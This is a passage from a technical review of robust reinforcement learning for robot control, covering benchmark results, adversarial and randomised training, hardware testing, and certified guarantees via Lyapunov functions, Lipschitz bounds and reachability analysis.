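The benchmark offers two test procedures. In one, the disruption is present during both training and testing, which tests whether a method can learn under these conditions. In the other, the disruption appears only during testing, which is closer to deployment on a machine that differs from the simulator in unknown ways. Gu and colleagues mostly score methods by their return in the deployment conditions. They don't search for the worst case or rank all the methods on a common scale.

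Their experiments cover only part of the benchmark:

| Task | Disruption | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half-cheetah, ordinary training | Random noise on observations or actions, with standard deviation 0.1 or 0.15 | Returns fall quickly as noise grows, more so if the noise is absent from training |
| Ant and hopper, a method for changing dynamics (OMPO) | Varying gravity and wind, or varying torso and foot length | Returns fall significantly compared with undisturbed conditions |
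| Robot arm opening a door or lifting an object, three robust methods | Door distance and handle height change together, or object position and colour do | RSC is more stable than ATLA and DBC, but may need more efficient training |
| Walker with a safety limit, two methods | Random noise on actions or on the measured safety cost | CRPO degrades quickly, and PCRPO holds up |
| Half-cheetah split between two controllers, two methods | Random noise on observations, actions or rewards | Both methods degrade |

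PCRPO did better with disturbances than without them, and Gu and colleagues suggest that a suitable amount of disturbance during training may improve performance in general. A result from one method on one robot is weak evidence for that, but it agrees with RARL's higher scores on the undisturbed walker and half-cheetah.

One experiment used a large language model as the attacker. Given a description of the task and the current state and reward, the model produced a false observation for the ant's controller. Its attacks lowered the return more than uniform random noise in the same range, and attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500. The experiment did not compare the language model with an adversary trained for the task.

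### The cost in performance, reliability and training time

Results conflict on how much robust training lowers performance in the nominal simulator. RARL's original tests show no loss, but in tests by Reddi and colleagues, four adversarial methods did worse than ordinary training. The loss seems to depend on how strong the adversary is, how wide the training range is and how good the ordinary baseline was. Few studies vary these factors separately.

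Zouitine and colleagues do not report returns in the nominal simulator separately, so their study can't settle the question. Their training curves show another drawback of robust training, which is slower early learning. On the walker, ordinary training and domain randomisation improve steeply at the start. RARL learns much later and settles only towards the end of the five million steps, while M2TD3 starts slowly but finishes highest. The methods might therefore rank differently with fewer training steps.

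The spread between seeds matters to anyone who deploys a single policy. On the ant, ordinary training averages 2,600 over the grid, with a standard deviation of 1,469 between seeds. Domain randomisation reduces the standard deviation to 143 and nearly triples the mean. The worst cell is less predictable. M2TD3's worst cell on the walker averages 2,214, with a standard deviation of 1,330. A policy one standard deviation below that average scores 884, less than domain randomisation's average of 1,318.

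A small spread can mean that a method fails consistently. In the walker's worst cell, the noisy-action method has a standard deviation of only 3.5 because nearly every seed fails, with an average return of 16.

### Comparisons published in 2026

Besides attacking RACER's policies with newly trained adversaries, Wu and colleagues tested them without an adversary. They varied masses, friction coefficients and joint damping, and averaged the return over all settings. RACER had the highest average on all four tasks and improved fastest early in training. But the study doesn't include domain randomisation, which optimises this kind of average.

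The same study shows how easily noise can look like an improvement. Wu and colleagues tried five weights, including zero, for RACER's penalty on disagreement between its value networks. On Walker-Run, the robustness score was 214 without the penalty and 239, 264, 205 and 216 as the weight rose from 0.00001 to 0.01. They recommend the weight that gave 264. With five seeds, each score has a standard error of about 20 to 25 points. With that much noise, five scores would typically span about 50 points even if the weight had no effect, and these span 58.

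This study, Kim and Sreenath's, and Lee and Lee's work on CoDRA, also from 2026, each tested a method on tasks and ranges chosen by the researchers who proposed it. The results may still be right, but independent tests on the same tasks would be more convincing.

### Does robustness to one change carry over to another?

Pinto and colleagues designed RARL on the assumption that robustness to forces carries over to mass and friction, and their sweeps support this to some extent. The adversary's behaviour on the hopper may explain how this happens. It pushed the robot horizontally to slow it down in the air, and pushed upward when the foot was on the ground, which reduced friction. The controller therefore trained in conditions similar to a slippery floor, although the friction coefficient never changed during training.

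Action disturbances carried over much less well in the tests by Zouitine and colleagues. The noisy-action policies performed well against the adversaries they had trained with, then did badly on the grid of masses and frictions:

| Robot | Against its own adversary | Mean over the grid | Worst cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 5,580 | 4,198 | −745 |
| Half-cheetah | 10,990 | 1,389 | −819 |
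| Hopper | 3,140 | 340 | 6 |
| Walker | 5,170 | 1,501 | 16 |

Ordinary training had a better worst cell on all four robots and a better mean on all but the ant, so practice against disturbed actions did not prepare the robustly trained policies for large changes in mass and friction. Those policies may still be robust to weak motors, which this grid doesn't test, although the first column is only an upper bound on their worst-case return under disturbed actions.

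Wu and colleagues' results contain a similar mismatch. The table shows the scores of QARL, the method they built RACER on. The first row gives its return against a newly trained adversary. The second gives its final robustness score, which they define as an average over changed dynamics with no adversary.

| Test | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
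| Newly trained adversary | 254 | 145 | 293 | 498 |
| Average over changed dynamics | 214 | 93 | 233 | 295 |

On Cartpole-Balance, the adversary did no visible harm, but changing the constants lowered even the average return by about 41 per cent. An engineer who relied on the adversary test would have overestimated how well the policy copes with a different cart and pole. The variation between seeds on this task is too small to explain that gap.

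The evidence is mixed on whether one method can make policies robust to disruptions in both observations and dynamics. ATLA, which trains against an adversary that corrupts the controller's observations, was less stable than RSC in door and lifting tasks where the surroundings changed. RSC generates extra training data for such changes. Eysenbach and colleagues had more success with a method that limits how much information a policy uses. Their policies coped better with missing observations, attacked observations, and changed masses and friction, without training on any of these disruptions. This may be because a policy that depends on little information has fewer ways to be misled. The best information limit differed between tests. For missing observations, the researchers set it at 0.1 bits per observation on the half-cheetah and 3 bits on the walker.

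Robustness to physical conditions that change during a run is harder to assess. OMPO was made for shifting dynamics, but its return still fell when Gu and colleagues varied gravity and wind. Their baseline was an undisturbed robot, so the loss combines the effect of unfamiliar values with the effect of change over time. Separating the two requires a second test with the same values held fixed throughout each run.

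*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* compares fixed constants with constants that drift by at most 0.001 per step. If a constant's range has length 1, crossing it at this rate takes 1,000 steps, the length of a complete run in *RRLS*. A policy that does well on the fixed grid may cope with such slow drift, because the robot has time to settle as conditions change. Its score on that grid is much weaker evidence of how it handles faster changes.

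### Tests on hardware

All the scores above come from simulators. Kim and Sreenath also simulated their quadrotor with a hanging load, and Reddi and colleagues simulated the four-legged robot they trained in a windy maze.

Physical tests usually cover fewer conditions. In tests by Lutter and colleagues on real pendulums, robust training helped when the researchers changed the masses by hand. But a pendulum is much simpler than a walking robot, and it makes no contact with the ground.

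Zouitine and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2019 work on a robot hand that solves a Rubik's Cube as a convincing application of domain randomisation. A demonstration like this shows that a policy trained in a randomised simulator can work on a complicated machine. To show how much of the success comes from the randomisation, researchers would also need to test a policy trained without it on the same machine.

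A hardware test includes differences that a simulated sweep leaves out, such as play in the joints, motor lag and sensor noise, all acting at once whether or not anyone listed them. But the tester has less control over the conditions, and can easily add weight to a robot but not easily halve the friction in its joints. Testers also tend to avoid the conditions most likely to break the robot, which are the ones a worst-case claim is about.

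If each robot leaves the factory with slightly different masses and motors, a hundred successful runs on one robot test only one set of constants. These runs provide some evidence about how often that robot falls, but very little about the next one. Bounding the share of robots on which the policy fails requires counting robots, not runs. If three robots drawn at random all pass, the bound from the previous section, with 95 per cent confidence, still allows the policy to fail on up to 63 per cent of the fleet. Getting that figure below 5 per cent takes 59 robots without a failure.

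## Can a guarantee be built into the policy or proved after training?

Testing a policy on 59 robots without a failure still leaves some conditions untested. Smoothing certificates cover untested conditions, but only for errors in the observations, and H-infinity theory gives exact answers only for linear systems. Researchers have used two strategies to get guarantees for neural network policies on machines that may differ from the model. One fixes part of the policy before training, so that a proof holds whatever training does to the rest. The other trains the policy first and then uses software to search for a proof.

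### Correcting every action

Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, let a network propose each action and then change the proposal as little as possible to make it stabilising. In the simpler of their two cases, they describe the machine by

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu + Gw, \qquad \|w\| \le \|Cx\|$$

Here $\dot x$ is the rate at which the state changes, $A$ and $B$ describe the nominal dynamics, and $w$ is the nominal model's total error. The matrix $C$ sets how large the error may be at each state. Within that limit, the error may depend on the state and on time in any way, so the description also covers nonlinear machines whose dynamics stay close enough to the linear model.

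Before any learning, a semidefinite program finds a linear controller $u = Kx$ and a matrix $P$ for which $V = x^\top P x$ is a Lyapunov function. Under every allowed error, $V$ shrinks at a rate of at least $\alpha$, so $\dot V \le -\alpha V$. That proof covers the linear controller but not a network. However, a computer can check the same inequality for any action at the current state, where

$$\dot V = 2x^\top P(Ax + Bu) + 2x^\top P G w$$

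The worst error points along $G^\top P x$ and is as long as the limit allows, which makes the last term $2\|G^\top P x\|\,\|Cx\|$. Requiring $\dot V \le -\alpha V$ even then, and moving everything without $u$ to the right-hand side, gives

$$\eta^\top u \le \zeta, \qquad \eta = 2B^\top P x, \qquad \zeta = -x^\top(2PA + \alpha P)x - 2\|G^\top P x\|\,\|Cx\|$$

At a given state, $\eta$ and $\zeta$ are known, so the allowed actions are those on one side of a flat boundary. At least one always exists, because $Kx$ satisfies the inequality. If the network proposes $\hat u$, the nearest allowed action is

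$$u = \hat u - \max\Big(0,\ \frac{\eta^\top \hat u - \zeta}{\eta^\top \eta}\Big)\,\eta$$

The correction leaves an allowed proposal unchanged and moves any other straight to the boundary. Its maximum with zero is the ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, so gradient methods can train the network with the correction in place.

Suppose a rod's tilt follows $\dot x = x + u + w$ with $|w| \le 0.5|x|$, so that without control it can grow at any rate from 0.5 to 1.5 per second. With $V = x^2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the Lyapunov condition at a tilt of one degree is $u \le -2$. The formula changes a network output of −0.5 to −2 and leaves an output of −3 unchanged. The proof holds for any network, including one with random weights. Han and colleagues, by contrast, enforce their Lyapunov condition only on average over sampled states.

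When the error limit also depends on the action, the boundary is curved, and the projection requires solving a small optimisation problem at every step instead of using the formula. On a cart-pole task with such a limit, the projection increased PPO's training time from 87 to 690 minutes. On a quadrotor, where the formula applies, it increased training time from 131 to 159 minutes.

### Five systems under attack

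Donti and colleagues tested the method on five simulated systems with three to six state variables. Two are generic systems with randomly drawn matrices, and the others are a cart-pole, a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, and a microgrid (a small local power network). After training, they ran each policy under ordinary disturbances and under an adversary that stays within the error limit. Every ten steps, the adversary uses gradient descent to find disturbances that raise the loss over the next 40 steps. The table gives average losses over 50 runs, where lower is better.

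| System and disturbance | Robust linear controller | Ordinary PPO | RARL | Projected, trained by planner | Projected, trained by PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic, flat boundary, ordinary | 253 | 21 | 27 | 69 | 33 |
| Generic, flat boundary, adversarial | 1,009 | unstable | unstable | 1,111 | 2,321 |
| Generic, curved boundary, ordinary | 199 | 82 | 147 | 69 | 80 |
| Generic, curved boundary, adversarial | 1,900 | unstable | unstable | 1,855 | 1,669 |
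| Cart-pole, ordinary | 10.2 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Cart-pole, adversarial | 42.2 | 172.1 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 16.3 |
| Quadrotor, ordinary | 13.8 | 7.7 | 12.2 | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| Quadrotor, adversarial | 64.8 | 137.6 | 63.1 | 25.7 | 26.5 |
| Microgrid, ordinary | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Microgrid, adversarial | 0.99 | unstable | 2.17 | 7.68 | 8.91 |

RARL did well under ordinary disturbances, with a lower loss than either projected policy on the first generic system, but the adversary destabilised it on both generic systems. The projected policies stayed stable everywhere, both during training and at the end.

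RARL also stayed stable on the other three systems. On the cart-pole, it had a slightly lower loss under attack than the planner-trained projected policy. On the microgrid, its loss was about a quarter of the projected policies', and the plain robust linear controller had an even lower loss. In an extra test with an H-infinity limit, RARL's loss under attack was 145, compared with 147 and 158 for the projected policies.

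The microgrid results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that $V$ decays but not that the network picks low-cost actions from the allowed set. The results also don't show that RARL is safe there, because its adversary only searches for harmful disturbances and can miss some.

How much the guarantee raises the loss under ordinary conditions depends on how the network learns. With PPO, the projection raised the loss by at most 57 per cent, on the first generic system, and by almost nothing on the microgrid. The increase was much larger for the planner, which knows the true dynamics. On the quadrotor, the projection raised its loss from 2.5 to 11.0.

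The proof needs a valid error limit. For the cart-pole and the quadrotor, Donti and colleagues fitted the limit on a grid with 50 values per variable, which doesn't prove that it holds between the grid points. They call their limits "potentially slightly inexact". The cart-pole's limit also covers only tilts up to 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees.

Second, the theorem assumes the controller adjusts its action continuously, but the simulated controllers hold each action for 0.01 to 0.05 seconds. The condition for the rod, $u \le -2x$ for a positive tilt, sets no upper limit on how hard the motor pushes back, so a network that outputs $u = -50x$ passes the check. If the motor holds that push for 0.05 seconds, the rod swings past upright to a tilt 1.5 times as large on the other side, even with a perfect model, and the swings keep growing. A discrete-time version of the condition would rule this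 out by setting both a minimum and a maximum push.

### Limiting how sharply a policy reacts

A guarantee of a different kind requires no model of the machine. A policy $\kappa$ has a *Lipschitz bound* $\gamma$ if

$$\|\kappa(x_1) - \kappa(x_2)\| \le \gamma\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

for every pair of inputs, so that a small error in the input can cause only a proportionally small change in the output. ($\gamma$ is not the discount factor here.) Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, build policies that satisfy such a bound at every moment of training, because the formula for the weights allows nothing else.

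The simplest construction, *spectral normalisation*, limits how much each layer can stretch its input and multiplies these limits to bound the whole network. The product can be far higher than the network's true bound. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true bound is 1, but the product of the two limits is 100. Keeping the product low therefore makes the network much smoother than necessary. The *Sandwich layer* constrains neighbouring weights jointly, which lets single layers stretch more while the whole network stays within the bound.

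The difference affected results when Barbara and colleagues trained policies for Pong, where a perfect score is 21. The last column gives the average size of the smallest attack that made the policy lose, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to the input.

| Policy | Bound $\gamma$ | Score without attack | Smallest winning attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | none (at least 738) | 20.1 | 19.5 |
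| Spectral normalisation | 10 | −19.4 | never learned to win |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

With a well-chosen bound, the Sandwich policy lost less than a point and withstood attacks about ten times as large. For policies trained to swing up a pendulum, a bound of 4 lowered the reward only from −153 to −157, and the policy kept the pendulum upright despite a 0.1-second delay that made the ordinary network fail. A bound of 3 was too strict and hurt performance.

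The attack sizes come from a gradient search, and the proof covers only the policy's sensitivity. In Pong, it would guarantee that an error leaves a single move unchanged if the best action's score led the next by more than $\sqrt2\,\gamma$ times the size of the error, but it would not guarantee the game's result. Low sensitivity also does not imply stability. A policy that never pushes the rod has a Lipschitz bound of 0, and the rod falls. For the discrete-time rod with a growth factor of 2, every policy with a bound below 1 fails because it cannot push hard enough to shrink the tilt.

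If a known controller already stabilises the machine, the small-gain theorem turns a Lipschitz bound on the network into a stability guarantee. Suppose the motor pushes back by 1.5 times the tilt and a network adds an output $v$, which is zero when the rod is upright. The next tilt is then $0.5x + v$. A constant extra push of one degree would settle the rod two degrees off upright, so the loop's gain from $v$ to the tilt is 2, and any network with a Lipschitz bound below 0.5 leaves the loop stable. If the growth factor may lie anywhere from 1.7 to 2.3, the gain rises to 5 and the network's bound has to stay below 0.2. More uncertainty about the machine therefore requires a tighter bound on the network. Barbara and colleagues don't take this step, which would require knowledge of the machine that their method otherwise doesn't need.

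### Training on sets of states

Software can also compute every state that a finished policy might reach. *Reachability analysis* starts from a set of possible states, passes it through the policy and the equations of motion, and repeats this for each time step. Exact sets are too expensive to compute, so the software encloses them in simpler shapes that are slightly too large. If the enclosure never touches an obstacle, neither does any real run of the model. With a reward that penalises the distance from a target $s^*$, the enclosures also give a lower bound on the return:

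$$L = -\sum_t \gamma^t \max_{s \in S_t} c^\top |s - s^*|$$

Here $S_t$ is the enclosure at step $t$, $c$ weights the state variables, and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. The bound uses the worst state in each set, even if no single run passes through all of these worst states.

The enclosures often grow too large to prove anything. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024; journal version by Wendl and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that reduces this growth. The method feeds the policy the whole box of readings within $\epsilon$ of the true state, rather than one false reading at a time as in adversarial training, and penalises the size of the resulting set of actions.

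The sets are *zonotopes*, each with a centre and a list of directions whose coefficients range from −1 to 1. Units that depend on the same reading share its coefficients, so zonotopes keep the dependencies that interval arithmetic loses. Only the nonlinear units add error. A ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 1 lies within 0.25 of the line $0.5z + 0.25$, so the enclosure must include that margin. If the input range lies entirely above or below zero, the unit is linear there and adds no error. Shrinking the sets therefore makes the policy less sensitive and the calculation more accurate.

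A small set of actions doesn't always mean a small set of reachable states. With a sensor error of up to one degree, the discrete-time rod stays within three degrees of upright at $k = 1.5$ and within two at $k = 2$. At $k = 1.2$ the actions vary less, but the range of angles widens to six degrees either side of upright. A second version of the method also penalises the spread in the estimated return, to account for later consequences. Wendl and colleagues found that penalising only the actions worked best for large errors but produced cautious, slower policies for small ones.

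The set-trained policies could be verified for errors up to nine times as large as ordinary policies could. The comparison with adversarial training is informative because it includes both a search and a proof. Policies trained against a particular attack did better than ordinary ones under that attack, but their proven returns were no better. On a task of steering a vehicle around an obstacle, the two training methods gave the following verification times in seconds:

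| Verification tool | Ordinary policy | Set-trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA | 423 | 2.0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 | 21 |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 4.5 |
| NNV | no proof | 1,903 |

A missing proof doesn't show that the ordinary policy is unsafe, since the other two tools did verify it.

The verified systems have two to six state variables, the networks have hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the proofs cover three to eight seconds of operation. Unlike a smoothing certificate, the proof allows a full-size error at every step and involves no sampling. But it requires the machine's equations and a limit on every uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues say that a mismatch between the model and the real system generally voids the guarantee.

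### Proving a learned Lyapunov function

Reachability analysis covers a few seconds, so to prove that a system settles and stays settled, researchers train a second network to act as a Lyapunov function and then check it. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) starts from the value function of a policy already trained with reinforcement learning and adds a learned correction. It also relaxes the usual condition that the Lyapunov function decrease at every step, letting it rise for a while as long as a weighted combination of its values over the next several steps is low enough.

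The two-variable loop from the parameter sweep shows why this helps. With $\theta = 0$, the loop is stable, but starting from $(1, 0)$, the sum of squares rises from 1 to 4.25 and falls below 1 only at the fifth step. It therefore fails the ordinary test, even though it falls by at least 60 per cent over five steps from any starting state.

Training checks such a condition only at sampled states, so it must still be proved for the states between them. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) uses a program called α,β-CROWN, which computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a box of inputs. If the bound is too loose to show whether the condition holds, the program splits the box into smaller ones and tries again, a procedure called *branch and bound*.

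Suppose that the function falls by $x^2 - x + 0.3$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. The minimum of this expression is 0.05, so the function always falls. Bounding the terms separately over the whole range gives −0.7, which is too loose to prove this. If the range is cut into 21 equal pieces, the same method gives a positive bound on every piece, which completes the proof. Cutting each of six variables into 21 pieces would give about 86 million boxes, and twelve variables would give about $7 \times 10^{15}$. Tighter bounds and selective cutting reduce these numbers, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

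The proof covers a region that fits inside a box and in which $V$ is below some level $\rho$. Since $V$ keeps falling, no run can leave this region, whereas a run might leave the box even if $V$ falls everywhere inside it. The program finds the largest provable $\rho$ by bisection.

The decrease in $V$ is hard to verify near the target, because it shrinks to zero there. For the discrete-time rod, $V = x^2$ falls by at least $0.36x^2$ a step, so a checker that tolerates errors of 0.0001 can't confirm the decrease for tilts below 0.017 degrees. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that such approximate proofs don't establish convergence near the target, and proposes a method that avoids this gap. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) leaves out a small region and works to a set accuracy.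 It tightens the bounds with limits on the network's curvature, so the program has to examine fewer boxes.

Another solution is to treat the neighbourhood of the target separately. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for an iron ball that a magnet holds in the air, a system with three state variables. The solver dReal proves the Lyapunov condition over the wider region. Close to the target, stability follows from the linearised system, whose eigenvalues all have real parts of −7.48 or lower, so small deviations die out. The certified region was smaller than the one in which the controller worked in simulation, as is usual for such proofs.

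Software has made the checking easier. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, switching from a Lyapunov condition to another property usually means changing a few lines of code. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that are positive away from the target by construction, so there are fewer conditions to check, and it enlarges the certified region without retraining. System size remains the obstacle, and the paper leaves systems with more state variables to future work.

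### Does the learning contribute anything to the certificate?

In the projection method, the certificate comes from the limit on model error and does not depend on learning. The semidefinite program finds $P$ before training starts, so the same proof covers an untrained network. The method's main practical advantage is that an auditor can check the model, the error limit and $P$ and ignore the network's weights. Training improves performance within the limit, and on the first generic system it reduced the loss from 253 to 33.

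The objection is weaker for set-based training. With the same equations and sensor error, two of the four tools could verify the set-trained policy but not the ordinary one. A learned Lyapunov function depends on training even more, since training produces the function that the software then checks. In both cases the proof is valid however the network was trained, but without suitable training there might be no proof to check.

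The engineer is right that the error limit determines what any of these proofs means for a real machine. Learning does not justify that limit, and measurements can justify it only partly. Even after 300 measurements of the model error within the limit, almost 1 per cent of further ones could exceed it. A controller that acts 50 times a second could then meet an excessive error every two seconds, while the proof requires that there be none. Widening the limit makes such errors rarer but leaves the network less freedom. For the continuous-time rod, doubling the limit raises the smallest allowed push from 2 to 2.5 times the tilt, and for some machines no controller can tolerate errors up to the wider limit.

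Even a correct limit on the model error isn't enough to guarantee a policy's behavior. Wendl and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged hopper, where the model error is zero because the simulator is the real system. They could only test the finished policy by attacking it, because they knew of no verification tool that can compute reachable sets for a robot that walks or hops.
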